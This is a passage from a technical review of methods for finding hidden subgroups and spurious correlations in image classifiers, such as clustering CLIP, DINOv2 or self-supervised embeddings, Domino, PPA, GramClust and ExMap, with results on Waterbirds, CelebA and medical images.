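The first expression is the square root of the difference between the chance that two views agree on the background and the chance that they disagree. The second is the same quantity for the class. If views agree on the background 90% of the time and on the class 78% of the time, the squared distances for background and class are in the ratio 0.80 to 0.56, so the background has the larger effect.

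This is plausible for bird photographs, since a random crop can miss the bird but rarely misses the background. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated these chances by training classifiers to tell two groups apart and counting their errors on altered images. In all four datasets they measured, the augmentations obscured the class more than the spurious attribute. The groups in the model are equally large, so the background dominates even though it is uncorrelated with the class. An encoder might therefore reveal an attribute whether or not that attribute misleads the classifier.

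The same rule should hold for irrelevant attributes, which gives self-supervised encoders an advantage over task-trained networks. In the earlier example, k-means sorted waterbirds by the direction they faced instead of by background. If training mirrors each view at random, two views agree on direction only half the time, so the distance for that attribute becomes zero and k-means is left with the background. Most of the encoders in this section trained on mirrored images. Someone who knows of an irrelevant attribute can remove it by varying it between views, even without knowing which attribute defines the hidden groups.

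Removing too much is the corresponding risk, and it's hard to check for. Tsirigotis and colleagues augmented coloured digits only with crops and blurring. They also used labelled probes to confirm that their encoders still contained the spurious attribute on each dataset where they trained with MoCo. A user who doesn't know the attribute couldn't run that test.

The studies also disagree about whether self-supervised embeddings keep the spurious attributes. Park and colleagues left coloured digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their self-supervised tests because their SimCLR models were already invariant to those attributes. If that is literally true, the embeddings contained no groups to find. For the digits, this may be because Park and colleagues used standard augmentations that changed the colours, which Tsirigotis and colleagues avoided. That doesn't explain corrupted CIFAR-10,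 where Tsirigotis and colleagues also changed the colours but could still identify the noise type from the embeddings. Perhaps "invariant" here means only that a classifier built on the features did about equally well on both groups, which can happen while the attribute is still present.

### Clustering the features directly

None of these experiments clusters a self-supervised encoder's features to get pseudo-groups for retraining. Chen and colleagues applied k-means to SimCLR's features, but to patches within a photograph instead of whole photographs. In some pictures the clusters followed parts of objects, such as a dog's facial features, and in others they roughly followed whole objects. Features from a network trained on labels gave similar clusters, but raw pixel colours didn't. So k-means can find meaningful structure in such features, but objects and their parts aren't necessarily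 what separates a hidden group.

The CelebA encoder from uLA would be a good place to start, since its probe's outputs were almost as useful for retraining as true gender labels. A fair test would use the same clustering and group DRO with that encoder and with a task-trained ResNet-50, and start the final classifier from the same weights both times.

*$A^2$* (2026) has the opposite aim. It studies self-supervised vision transformers and changes their input so that the spurious correlation doesn't enter the representation.

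## The case for large pretrained models

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs. These presumably show gulls on beaches and rooftops as well as over water, so CLIP had a better chance than an encoder trained only on Waterbirds of representing the bird and the background separately. To match images with their captions, it also had to represent what captions mention, such as objects, places and styles, which a person looking through a cluster could name. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their method, Domino, on the expectation that images will group by these attributes.

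Clustering a classifier's own features requires its weights, but many commercial models return only a prediction through an API. With an outside encoder, the predictions are enough. The same approach extends to tasks besides classification. *VISLIX* (2025) examines an object detector's errors by cropping the region around each one, embedding the crops with BLIP-2, another vision-language model, and looking for dense regions in a UMAP reduction. For a car detector, one cluster of errors came from airports and another involved motorcycles.

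However, an outside encoder contains no information about which attributes the classifier relies on. Domino adds that information by clustering the classifier's predictions along with the embeddings.

### How Domino works

Domino needs a labelled validation set and the classifier's predictions on it. It has four steps:

1. Embed each image with CLIP or a similar model. If the embedding is large, reduce it to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis.
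2. Fit a mixture of 25 clusters to the embeddings, labels and predictions together.
3. Return the clusters in which the labels and the predictions differ most.
4. Find a phrase that describes each of these clusters.

The mixture in step 2 maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

*P(S_j)* is the share of images in cluster *j*, *z_i* is the embedding of image *i*, *y_i* is its label and *ŷ_i* is the class the classifier predicts. Each cluster has a Gaussian for the embeddings and a set of frequencies each for the labels and predictions. The model treats an image's embedding, label and prediction as independent within a cluster.

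The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 90% of the images in one cluster and 10% in another. With γ = 1, a "waterbird" prediction favours the first cluster by 2.2 on the log scale. An image with that prediction that lies at the second cluster's centre will still go to the second cluster if the two centres are one standard deviation apart in five of the 128 dimensions. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the centres would have to be that far apart in 44 dimensions. They had first tried adding the classifier's loss to the embedding as one more dimension, but this often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

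Domino also found that starting from k-means gave clusters that mixed correct predictions with mistakes. It therefore starts each cluster from one combination of true and predicted class, such as landbirds classified as waterbirds. This also reduces a weakness in step 3. A cluster with equal numbers of landbirds classified as waterbirds and waterbirds classified as landbirds would show no overall difference between its labels and predictions, however many mistakes it held.

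### Three kinds of hidden group

To compare methods on more than a few datasets, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a classifier and a known group on which the classifier does badly. The groups are of three kinds:

- **Rare groups** are subclasses that make up 1% to 10% of their class.
- **Correlated groups** are the images that break a link between the label and another attribute. The correlation coefficient ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.
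- **Mislabelled groups** are subclasses in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

If both classes and both values of the attribute are equally common, correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 mean that class and attribute match in 60% to 90% of images. The correlation in the Waterbirds training set is about 0.87, stronger than in any of these settings.

| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
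| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For the images, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset. They counted a setting only if the classifier's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the group than on the other images.

A trained classifier may also fail on other groups that nobody has labelled, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. The evaluation therefore also includes tests with simulated classifiers, which are random predictions with chosen error rates. For photographs, a simulated classifier is right 40% of the time within the group and 75% outside it, where its mistakes follow no pattern.

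### The same clustering with different embeddings

Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's mixture model fixed and changed only the embedding. For classifiers trained on photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. The gap between CLIP and the activations was much smaller for correlated groups.

Correlated groups make up just over half of the photographic settings, so the gap for the other two kinds must be well above 15 points. For example, if the average counts every setting equally and the gap were 5 points for correlated groups, it would be about 26 points for the others.

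This is the most direct evidence for large pretrained models, but the classifiers were at a disadvantage. They started from random weights and trained for at most ten epochs on the task's images, whereas most of the task-trained networks in the earlier experiments started from ImageNet weights. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the lack of pretraining. A classifier fine-tuned from BiT would make a fairer comparison.

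CLIP tied with BiT, which was trained on labelled photographs without captions. For trained classifiers, the result therefore supports broad pretraining but doesn't show that text helps. The evidence that text helps comes from the simulated classifiers, which have no activations to compare.

| Data | Embedding trained with text | Best embedding trained without text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 0.57 (CLIP) | 0.48 (BiT) |
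| Chest X-rays | 0.77 (ConVIRT) | 0.70 (BiT) |
| Brain recordings | 0.70 (EEG-CLIP) | 0.53 (seizure classifier) |

On photographs, even a network with random weights scored about 0.34, so much of the score must come from the labels and predictions in the mixture, or from simple image properties that an untrained network preserves.

The clustering algorithm can matter more than the embedding. When Eyuboglu and colleagues gave several algorithms the same CLIP embeddings, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64 on rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, and GEORGE's clustering came second with about 0.31. This 33-point gap is more than twice the average gap between CLIP and the classifier's activations.

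Domino's overall success rate was still modest. It identified the group in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 points more than earlier methods.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) improved on Domino in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, still using pretrained features. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, then selects a fixed share of the images that have high loss and many links to one another. On the same benchmark, its precision-at-10 was 9 to 11 points higher than Domino's for each kind of group.

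### Why the kind of group matters

For a correlated group, the classifier's own features should already encode the attribute it relies on, and much of the group can be identified from the classifier's mistakes. The simplest method in the comparison ignores embeddings and sorts images by true and predicted class. It beat Domino on correlated groups in photographs. In FACTS, adding CLIP to a biased model's scores helped only slightly. The choice of embedding may therefore matter least for spurious correlations, which Waterbirds and CelebA test.

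Large pretrained models may be more useful when the hidden group is rare. Suppose 3% of the images in a class of boats show canoes. A classifier trained from scratch is unlikely to learn to represent canoes as a distinct kind of boat, whereas CLIP and BiT were probably trained on many images of canoes, with captions or labels that distinguish them from other boats. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues took their rare subclasses from datasets such as ImageNet, whose categories suit models pretrained on photographs. In Sohoni and colleagues' digit task, BiT features did not reveal the rare eights.

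When a group is mislabelled, training on the class labels can damage the classifier's embedding. If a fifth of the canoes are labelled "not a boat", a network that fits those labels has to separate these canoes from the rest. An encoder trained without the labels isn't pushed to separate them. Once such a group is found, its labels need to be corrected. Group DRO would instead push the new classifier harder to fit the wrong labels.

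It is less clear which kind of group is hardest to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues report generally lower scores for rare groups, whatever the embedding, and attribute this to the small number of examples. But when Yu and colleagues ran Domino on the benchmark, correlated groups scored lowest, with a precision-at-10 of 36%, compared with 53% for rare groups and 52% for mislabelled ones. The size of the advantage for each kind of group may therefore depend on details of the test.

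### Medical images

The text-trained embeddings for X-rays and brain recordings weren't large general models. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained ConVIRT on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from the same collection as the tests, but from different patients. A second X-ray model, MIMIC-CLIP, learned from about 90,000 pairs of X-rays and reports, and EEG-CLIP learned from only 6,254 brain recordings with neurologists' notes. Seizure detection was also a small part of EEG-CLIP's training, so the model wasn't independent of the task.

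These results are stronger evidence for training on text from the relevant field than for training at large scale. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected ordinary CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, and they assume that the text mentions the attributes that might define a hidden group. In tests on trained X-ray classifiers, the classifiers' own activations again did worst on rare and mislabelled groups, but were competitive with the text-trained embeddings on correlated groups.

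Newer work suggests that specialised text may not be necessary. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used Domino to look for subgroups on which classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions performed poorly. They removed the true labels from Domino's mixture model so that a hospital could also apply it to new, unlabelled images. On X-rays, ordinary CLIP did about as well as BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text.

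Two artefacts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, were first added to the X-rays so that each correlated with the disease label. The lines were treated as recorded and the tag as hidden. Domino received no information about either, but its clusters still revealed the large differences in accuracy associated with the tag.

On the unaltered X-rays, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Accuracy varied much less between groups based on recorded attributes, such as age and sex.

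A large difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the embedding found a meaningful group, because the mixture also uses the predictions. One skin-lesion cluster had 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them, so at least about 680 of the benign lesions must have been false alarms. With an exponent of 50 on the predictions, a cluster might form largely because the classifier called its members malignant. Bissoto and colleagues tried to guard against this by choosing the exponent just before the clusters became much less uniform in their recorded attributes.

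The clusters matched the colour and size of skin lesions well but mixed patients of different sexes. On the X-rays, they didn't match sex, age or ethnicity. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that recorded attributes often miss the main sources of variation. Clustering CLIP's features is therefore a poor substitute for recording patients' sex if a hospital wants to monitor differences between the sexes.

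*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch. It compared clusters of image features with the recorded attribute most closely tied to the classifier's failures, which was age for retinal photographs, body site for skin lesions and beam direction for chest X-rays. Normalised mutual information was only 0.08 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 means the clusters carry no information about the attribute and 1 means they determine it.

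Their own method, CAPRA, predicts named attributes from the image and corrects the predictions using a small set of images with recorded attributes. It scored 0.43 to 0.68. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from increasing the labelled share from 2% to 5%. If someone can name the likely attributes and label a few images, predicting those attributes may work better than clustering, though clustering is still useful for attributes nobody has thought of.

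### How far apart the groups are in CLIP's embedding

Differences between groups that make CLIP a worse classifier could make its embedding better for clustering. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 foundation models on nine benchmarks using zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose name is closest to it in the shared space. The largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, 80.7 points, was on Living-17, where one class, apes, includes both gibbons and gorillas. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network averaged 86.7% there but scored 6.0% on the worst subclass.

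Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies that a gap in zero-shot accuracy between groups means the groups have different distributions in the embedding. But zero-shot accuracy also depends on where the text encoder places the class name. If "ape" is closer to images of gorillas than to images of gibbons, the model will classify gibbons less accurately, even if the two groups of images are fairly close together.

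Zhang and Ré also measured distances between images directly. In CLIP models, worst-group error was higher when images of the same class but different groups were further apart. This is encouraging for clustering, but the average distance combines two things:

$$\mathbb E\,\|a-b\|^2=\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_a+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_b$$

Here *a* and *b* are random images from two groups, the μ's are the groups' centres and the Σ's describe their spread. Clustering needs the first term to be large compared with the variation in other directions. The average distance between images from two widely scattered groups would be large even if the groups had the same centre.

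A linear probe gives stronger evidence about the background. When Zhang and Ré trained one on CLIP's frozen ResNet-50 features to predict the class in Waterbirds, its accuracy averaged 93.5% but was only 7.9% on the worst group. The features do contain information about the bird, because a small network trained on them with a contrastive loss reached 83.7% worst-group accuracy. The background was apparently easier for the probe to use, so the probe's mistakes could serve as pseudo-group labels, as in DeFund.

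A probe trained on the features of a larger CLIP model, which uses a vision transformer, reached 65.9% worst-group accuracy. The result for one version of CLIP therefore may not hold for another, and the version that classifies better is again likely to be worse at detecting hidden groups.

The shape of the groups matters too. In CelebA, Yu and colleagues found that groups defined by hair colour and gender sometimes had as much variance as the broader sets they came from, or more. But the narrower groups were always more compact by their measure based on links between nearest neighbours. K-means minimises variance, so it could miss groups like these. Methods that follow neighbours would have a better chance of finding them.

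### CLIP or DINOv2?

DINOv2 is a self-supervised foundation model, trained on a large collection of images without captions. Its embedding may therefore keep visual attributes that captions rarely mention, such as texture or lighting.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO using pairs of images that one model places close together and the other far apart. CLIP grouped images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even when their style or setting differed, while DINO grouped images that looked alike. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) uses photographs from ten ImageNet classes with text labels laid over them. CLIP clustered the photographs by the text, and DINOv2 clustered them by visual features.

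CLIP might therefore be the better choice when the hidden attribute is a watermark or a hospital tag with writing on it. But irrelevant writing could obscure the hidden group in CLIP's clusters. DINOv2 looks more promising for an attribute such as dim lighting, provided that training hasn't removed lighting information from its features. CLIP's insensitivity to setting could also be a problem on Waterbirds, where the setting defines the groups, although the linear probe shows that at least one CLIP model keeps a strong background signal.

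Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, ran k-means on DINOv2 and CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits to trace generated faces to training data, rather than to infer hidden groups. They removed one of 12 clusters at a time, retrained an image generator and recorded which removal changed each generated face most. That cluster was also the nearest to the face in 32% of cases when they used DINOv2 for both clustering and distance, and in 15% when they used CLIP. Chance would give about 8%. The generator worked in DINOv2's space, which may have favoured DINOv2 clusters.

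None of these comparisons tests how well the clusters recover a known hidden group. A direct test would run the same clustering on both embeddings for rare, correlated and mislabelled groups, since the better encoder could depend on the type of group.

### Describing a cluster in words

After clustering, CLIP has an advantage over DINOv2 because its text network can help name the clusters. Domino averages the embeddings of a cluster's images, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result. For a cluster of waterbirds on land, subtracting the waterbird average should remove most of what waterbirds share and leave the land background.

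The list of phrases must include a suitable description. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For CelebA, they had a language model fill in templates such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". Across the photographic settings, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first for 35% of rare groups, 41% of correlated groups and 39% of mislabelled groups. It ranked the name or a synonym in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

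The subtraction works best if a background shifts the embedding in much the same way whatever object is in front of it. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this by pasting objects onto backgrounds and comparing the embedding of the combined picture with the sum of the embeddings of its parts. For networks of similar size, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 (a newer vision-language model), 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

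These scores may exaggerate the difference. Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone in a vision-language model's embedding space, so even unrelated pictures can have similar embeddings. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the test would give 0.84 without any real additivity. A control with unrelated objects and backgrounds would show how much of the score comes from this baseline similarity.

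If the attribute is known, text descriptions can replace clustering. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) infers whether a Waterbirds image shows land or water by comparing it with descriptions of the two backgrounds, then uses the result as a pseudo-group label. This requires someone to suspect beforehand that the background matters.

A description can also mislead readers about the cause of the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that text from an outside model has no connection to the classifier's reasoning and may reflect the outside model's biases. For instance, if the images in a cluster all show water, the classifier may be responding to the colour blue.

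CB-SLICE, the alternative from Konforti and colleagues, uses a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the classifier's wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified images by their scores on them. To describe a cluster, it changes one concept at a time and checks which changes would most affect whether an image belongs to the cluster. Konforti and colleagues report that this recovers known biases better than existing methods. The classifier's own concepts supply the cluster names, but the method requires a classifier built this way and a set of concepts chosen in advance.

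## When generic embeddings group the data by the wrong attribute

Clustering images by a pretrained encoder's embeddings can produce coherent groups that are unrelated to a classifier's mistakes. This can happen in three ways. The embedding may not contain the attribute that defines the hidden groups. It may contain the attribute but vary more with something else, which then determines the clusters. Or the clusters may follow a real attribute that makes no difference to the classifier's accuracy.

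Each problem needs a different remedy. If the attribute is missing, the only option is to use other features. If other variation outweighs it, one can try to reduce that variation. If the clusters are irrelevant, the features need to include some information about the classifier. It isn't always obvious which problem has occurred. For example, when BiT's features failed to give the digit eight its own cluster, the information that distinguishes eights could have been missing or outweighed, and one would need a probe to tell which.

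### Attributes nobody would think to look for

Photographs carry traces, often invisible to people, of the camera and of how software compressed and resized the file. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders had picked up these traces. They processed ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings and trained linear probes to recover the settings. With the best vision-language encoders, the probes could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing, each with over 80% accuracy. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

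Ramos and colleagues tested for traces of the camera itself by covering 95% of each picture, so that the subject would reveal little about which camera took it. Probes on every vision-language encoder still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and probes on some encoders exceeded 30%. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

Ramos and colleagues tested whether such traces also organise the embedding by counting how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for CLIP, 59.0% for SigLIP and 54.1% for DINOv2. Chance would give about 50% if the two types were equally common. If probes can read camera type from DINOv2, as they can other camera settings, then it is a clear case of an attribute that the embedding contains but that other attributes outweigh.

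In a t-SNE plot of CLIP's embedding, however, some regions consisted largely of photographs from one type of camera. Clusters in this embedding could partly reflect camera type, which is irrelevant to a classifier that ignores it. The CelebA faces that grouped by background colour in Delzer and Bender's plots show the same problem more visibly.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace these attributes to correlations in the pretraining data. In a large web collection, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Focal length therefore helps match images to captions, so the encoder learns to represent it.

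They tested this explanation by recompressing ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and training a ResNet-50 on each of several versions. When they assigned the settings at random, a probe on the trained network identified the setting at close to chance level, so the network's features held almost no information about it. When they gave every class its own setting, a plot of the features for two classes showed them separated by JPEG setting, with the classes almost completely mixed.

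The networks had the same architecture and trained on the same photographs, so the difference came from whether compression predicted the label. A generic encoder may therefore lack an attribute that was useless in its training data, while a classifier that uses the attribute as a shortcut has features that cluster by it. This is a strong argument for the task-trained embedding when a shortcut is invisible or unusual, although a perfect correlation is an extreme case that leaves no minority group to find.

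An earlier layer sometimes encodes an attribute more strongly than the last one does. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, probes already recognised compression settings accurately from the output of the second of five blocks. Their accuracy peaked at the third block and fell in the deeper ones. Augmentations can also weaken attributes, and adding colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion made the network much less sensitive to both processing and camera settings.

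### Taking the class out of CLIP's features

The class itself is often one of the strongest attributes in an embedding. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, remove it from CLIP's features before inferring groups. Their method, PPA, embeds each class name with CLIP's text network, using a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird", and makes these embeddings the rows of a matrix *Z*. It then multiplies every image embedding by

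$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

This removes only the part of the embedding that lies along the class-name directions. With two classes, it removes two of the 1,024 dimensions of CLIP's ResNet-50 embedding.

PPA trains a linear probe to predict the class from what remains, and treats the images it misclassifies as the minority group of each class. With much of the evidence about the bird gone, the probe should rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues show this for linear regression, where removing some of the true features changes the weight on the spurious feature from γ to

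$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^{\top} r_o}{r_s^{\top} r_s}$$

Here *r_s* is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining features can't predict, and *r_o* is the corresponding part of what the removed features contributed. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated, as water backgrounds and waterbirds are.

On the Waterbirds training set, the probe's mistakes included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, with a precision of 44.3%. JTT found 44 of them, with a precision of 24.1%. The mistakes of CLIP's zero-shot classifier included only 26, with a precision of 15.6%.

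PPA then trains a second linear classifier to predict the pseudo-groups, corrects for their unequal sizes, and adds up the weights of the groups in each class. The table shows PPA's worst-group accuracy in percent with and without the projection. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
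| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Pseudo-groups without projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Pseudo-groups with projection | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| True groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The projection adds 21 points on CelebA but less than 3 on the other two datasets, where there was little left to gain. Zhu and colleagues selected their models by worst-group accuracy on validation images with true group labels.

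PPA's projection could also help k-means when it clusters all the classes together, although PPA itself does no clustering. In the earlier example, birds differ in background and in the direction they face. If the projection removed the class completely, k-means would find the background once background moved the embedding about 1.14 times as far as direction did, compared with 2.3 times when clustering within the waterbird class. Projecting before clustering within a class would help less, because the class already varies little there.

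Taking the class directions from text matters because the difference between the average waterbird image and the average landbird image also includes the background. If the background moves the embedding 1.5 times as far as the bird type does, and the two match in 95% of images, this difference contains 1.35 units of background for every unit of bird type. Projecting out the difference would therefore remove more of the background than of the bird type.

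Text directions may have the same problem to a smaller degree. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores only 54.2% on the worst Waterbirds group when it classifies by class names alone, so the names may be associated with backgrounds too. The method also needs classes that CLIP's text network represents well, which is doubtful for many medical labels. It can help with an attribute that the class outweighs, but it can't restore one that CLIP never encoded. Training the probe on class labels filters out attributes that don't predict the class.

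A similar approach can remove a nuisance other than the class. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to frozen encoders and trained it so that a probe could no longer predict the JPEG setting, while keeping the new features close to the old ones. The training needs labels for the nuisance, which they made by recompressing ImageNet. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other processing and camera traces, and object recognition stayed as accurate or improved slightly. Someone who suspects that CLIP's clusters follow image quality could apply such a layer before clustering. But if image quality defines the hidden groups, the layer would remove the information needed to find them.

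### Clustering by style

*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the hidden attribute affects an image's visual statistics, such as its textures and colours. Its method, GramClust, clusters images by these statistics.

A convolutional layer describes an image at *M* positions, with one number per channel at each position. If φ(x) is the matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel, the Gram matrix of the image is

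$$G(x)=\frac{1}{M}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix is the product of two channels, averaged over all positions. A large entry means that two visual patterns tend to appear in the same places, wherever those are in the picture. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting change the photograph so that its Gram matrices match the painting's.

GramClust works as follows:

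1. Start with a VGG-19, an older convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Train it on the task's labels for one epoch and then freeze it.
2. Compute each training image's Gram matrix at a deep layer, scale it to unit length and compress it with a random projection.
3. Run k-means with two clusters on all the classes together, then split each cluster by class label.
4. Train a ResNet-50 with group DRO on the resulting pseudo-groups.

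The features are therefore only partly generic. The single epoch serves the same purpose as SPARE's early stopping.

Roburin and colleagues compared three kinds of features, using the same group DRO settings for each. The figures below are worst-group accuracy in percent, except those for COCO-on-Places, which are accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

| Features clustered | Waterbirds | CelebA | COCO-on-Places |
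| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 65.0 | 42.4 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 76.2 | 53.7 | 71.6 |
| VGG-19, channel means and variances | 85.3 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| VGG-19, Gram matrix | 85.3 | 77.9 | 72.4 |
| None (true groups) | 83.9 | 85.7 | 79.0 |

The gap between the ResNet-50 and the Gram matrix doesn't isolate the effect of style statistics, because the network and the layer change too. Other parts of the method may also differ, since the ResNet-50 figures are identical to those that Roburin and colleagues list for GEORGE. In the two VGG-19 rows, which use the same network and layer, including the relations between channels adds 8 points over the simpler statistics on CelebA but nothing on Waterbirds.

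On Waterbirds, the clusters matched the true background for 93.4% of validation images. Guessing would score 50%, since about half of the images have each background. Roburin and colleagues suggest that some of the mismatches are faults in the labels, such as "land" scenes that contain a lot of water. This might explain why the pseudo-groups led to slightly higher accuracy than the true groups.

Deeper layers gave better matches than shallow ones, but compression traces were easiest to detect in the middle layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The best layer therefore depends on the attribute, and no single layer is reliable when the attribute is unknown.

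Gram matrices can help when an attribute is present but the object's shape and position outweigh it. They are probably a poor choice for small objects such as the chest drain in the X-ray example, which would occupy only a few positions and nearly disappear in the average. Style statistics may also reflect differences in lighting or image quality that don't affect the classifier, and one epoch of training on the task can only partly prevent this.

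COCO-on-Places, where several backgrounds are tied to different objects, remains difficult. Even GramClust with settings chosen using pseudo-groups reached only 73.2%, barely better than ordinary training.

### Clustering explanations

Features can describe parts of an image that don't affect the classifier's output. *ExMap*, by Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), instead clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It produces them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network. In its usual form, the rule gives neuron *k* the relevance

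$$R_k=\sum_{l}\frac{z_{kl}}{z_l+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_l)}\,R_l$$

Here *z_kl* is the input that neuron *k* sends to neuron *l* in the next layer, *z_l* is the total input to *l*, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. At the first layer, this gives a value for every pixel.

ExMap shrinks the heatmaps of the validation images, clusters them across all classes, and splits the clusters by class to form pseudo-groups. It then retrains only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of images from each pseudo-group, a procedure called DFR. Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with clustering the classifier's features, as GEORGE does, and then applying DFR. They call these features "raw features", but they didn't compare heatmaps with clusters of the raw images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in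 percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Features clustered | Heatmaps clustered | True groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 76.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Coloured digits | 39.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| UrbanCars, background only | 55.6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| UrbanCars, object only | 50.8 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 84.7 |

Heatmaps did better than features on every dataset, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The features scored far higher here than in GEORGE's original results on Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that the clustering method, the choice of images or the retraining can matter much more than the switch to heatmaps.

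The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about either kind of cluster. Each class in the validation set is split equally between the two backgrounds, so even random pseudo-groups would give DFR roughly balanced data. CelebA is a better test because only 6% of the blond faces in its validation set are men.

The advantage of clustering heatmaps was larger when UrbanCars had both shortcuts at once. When both the background and the nearby object were unusual, accuracy dropped by 69.0 points with ordinary training, 63.4 with clustered features and 30.7 with clustered heatmaps. Clustering features also made the classifier slightly more sensitive to an unusual object than ordinary training, while clustering heatmaps made it less sensitive to both attributes. SPARE had kept the drop from both being unusual much smaller, though in a different experiment.

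These results seem to conflict with Delzer and Bender's finding that automatic clustering of such maps almost never gave usable groups. This may be partly because ExMap clusters all the classes together. In the coloured digits, about 1% of each class has the unusual colour, but each colour makes up about half of the whole validation set, so neither cluster has to be small.

Clustering heatmaps is meant to avoid irrelevant clusters, because variation that doesn't affect the prediction should barely change the heatmap. The method requires access to the classifier's weights and depends on the heatmaps explaining its predictions accurately. Heatmaps also show where the relevant pixels are but not what they depict, so a lake and a forest behind similar birds could give similar maps. Chakraborty and colleagues report mistakes on pictures where the bird appears with people or other birds.

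### Splitting an embedding into concepts

Clustering normally puts each image in one cluster, even if several attributes matter. Concept decomposition instead describes an image as a sum of parts. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, cut the images that a classifier assigns to a class into patches and record the activations of its last hidden layer in a matrix *A*, with one row per patch. They then solve

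$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

Each column of *W* is a concept, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch. Since no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. A photograph of a gull over the sea can contain both a bird concept and a water concept, so neither has to outweigh the other.

To find which concepts lead to errors, Vitry and colleagues use misclassified images from a held-out set with class labels but no group labels. They move each image's activations one step in the direction that most reduces the classifier's loss, then check which concepts switch on or off. When the classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the easiest correction is to add water, since the bird is already there, and when it makes the opposite mistake with a landbird on water, the easiest correction is to remove the water. A concept's score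 is the average of how often it switches on in missed members of the class and how often it switches off in images wrongly assigned to the class, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction.

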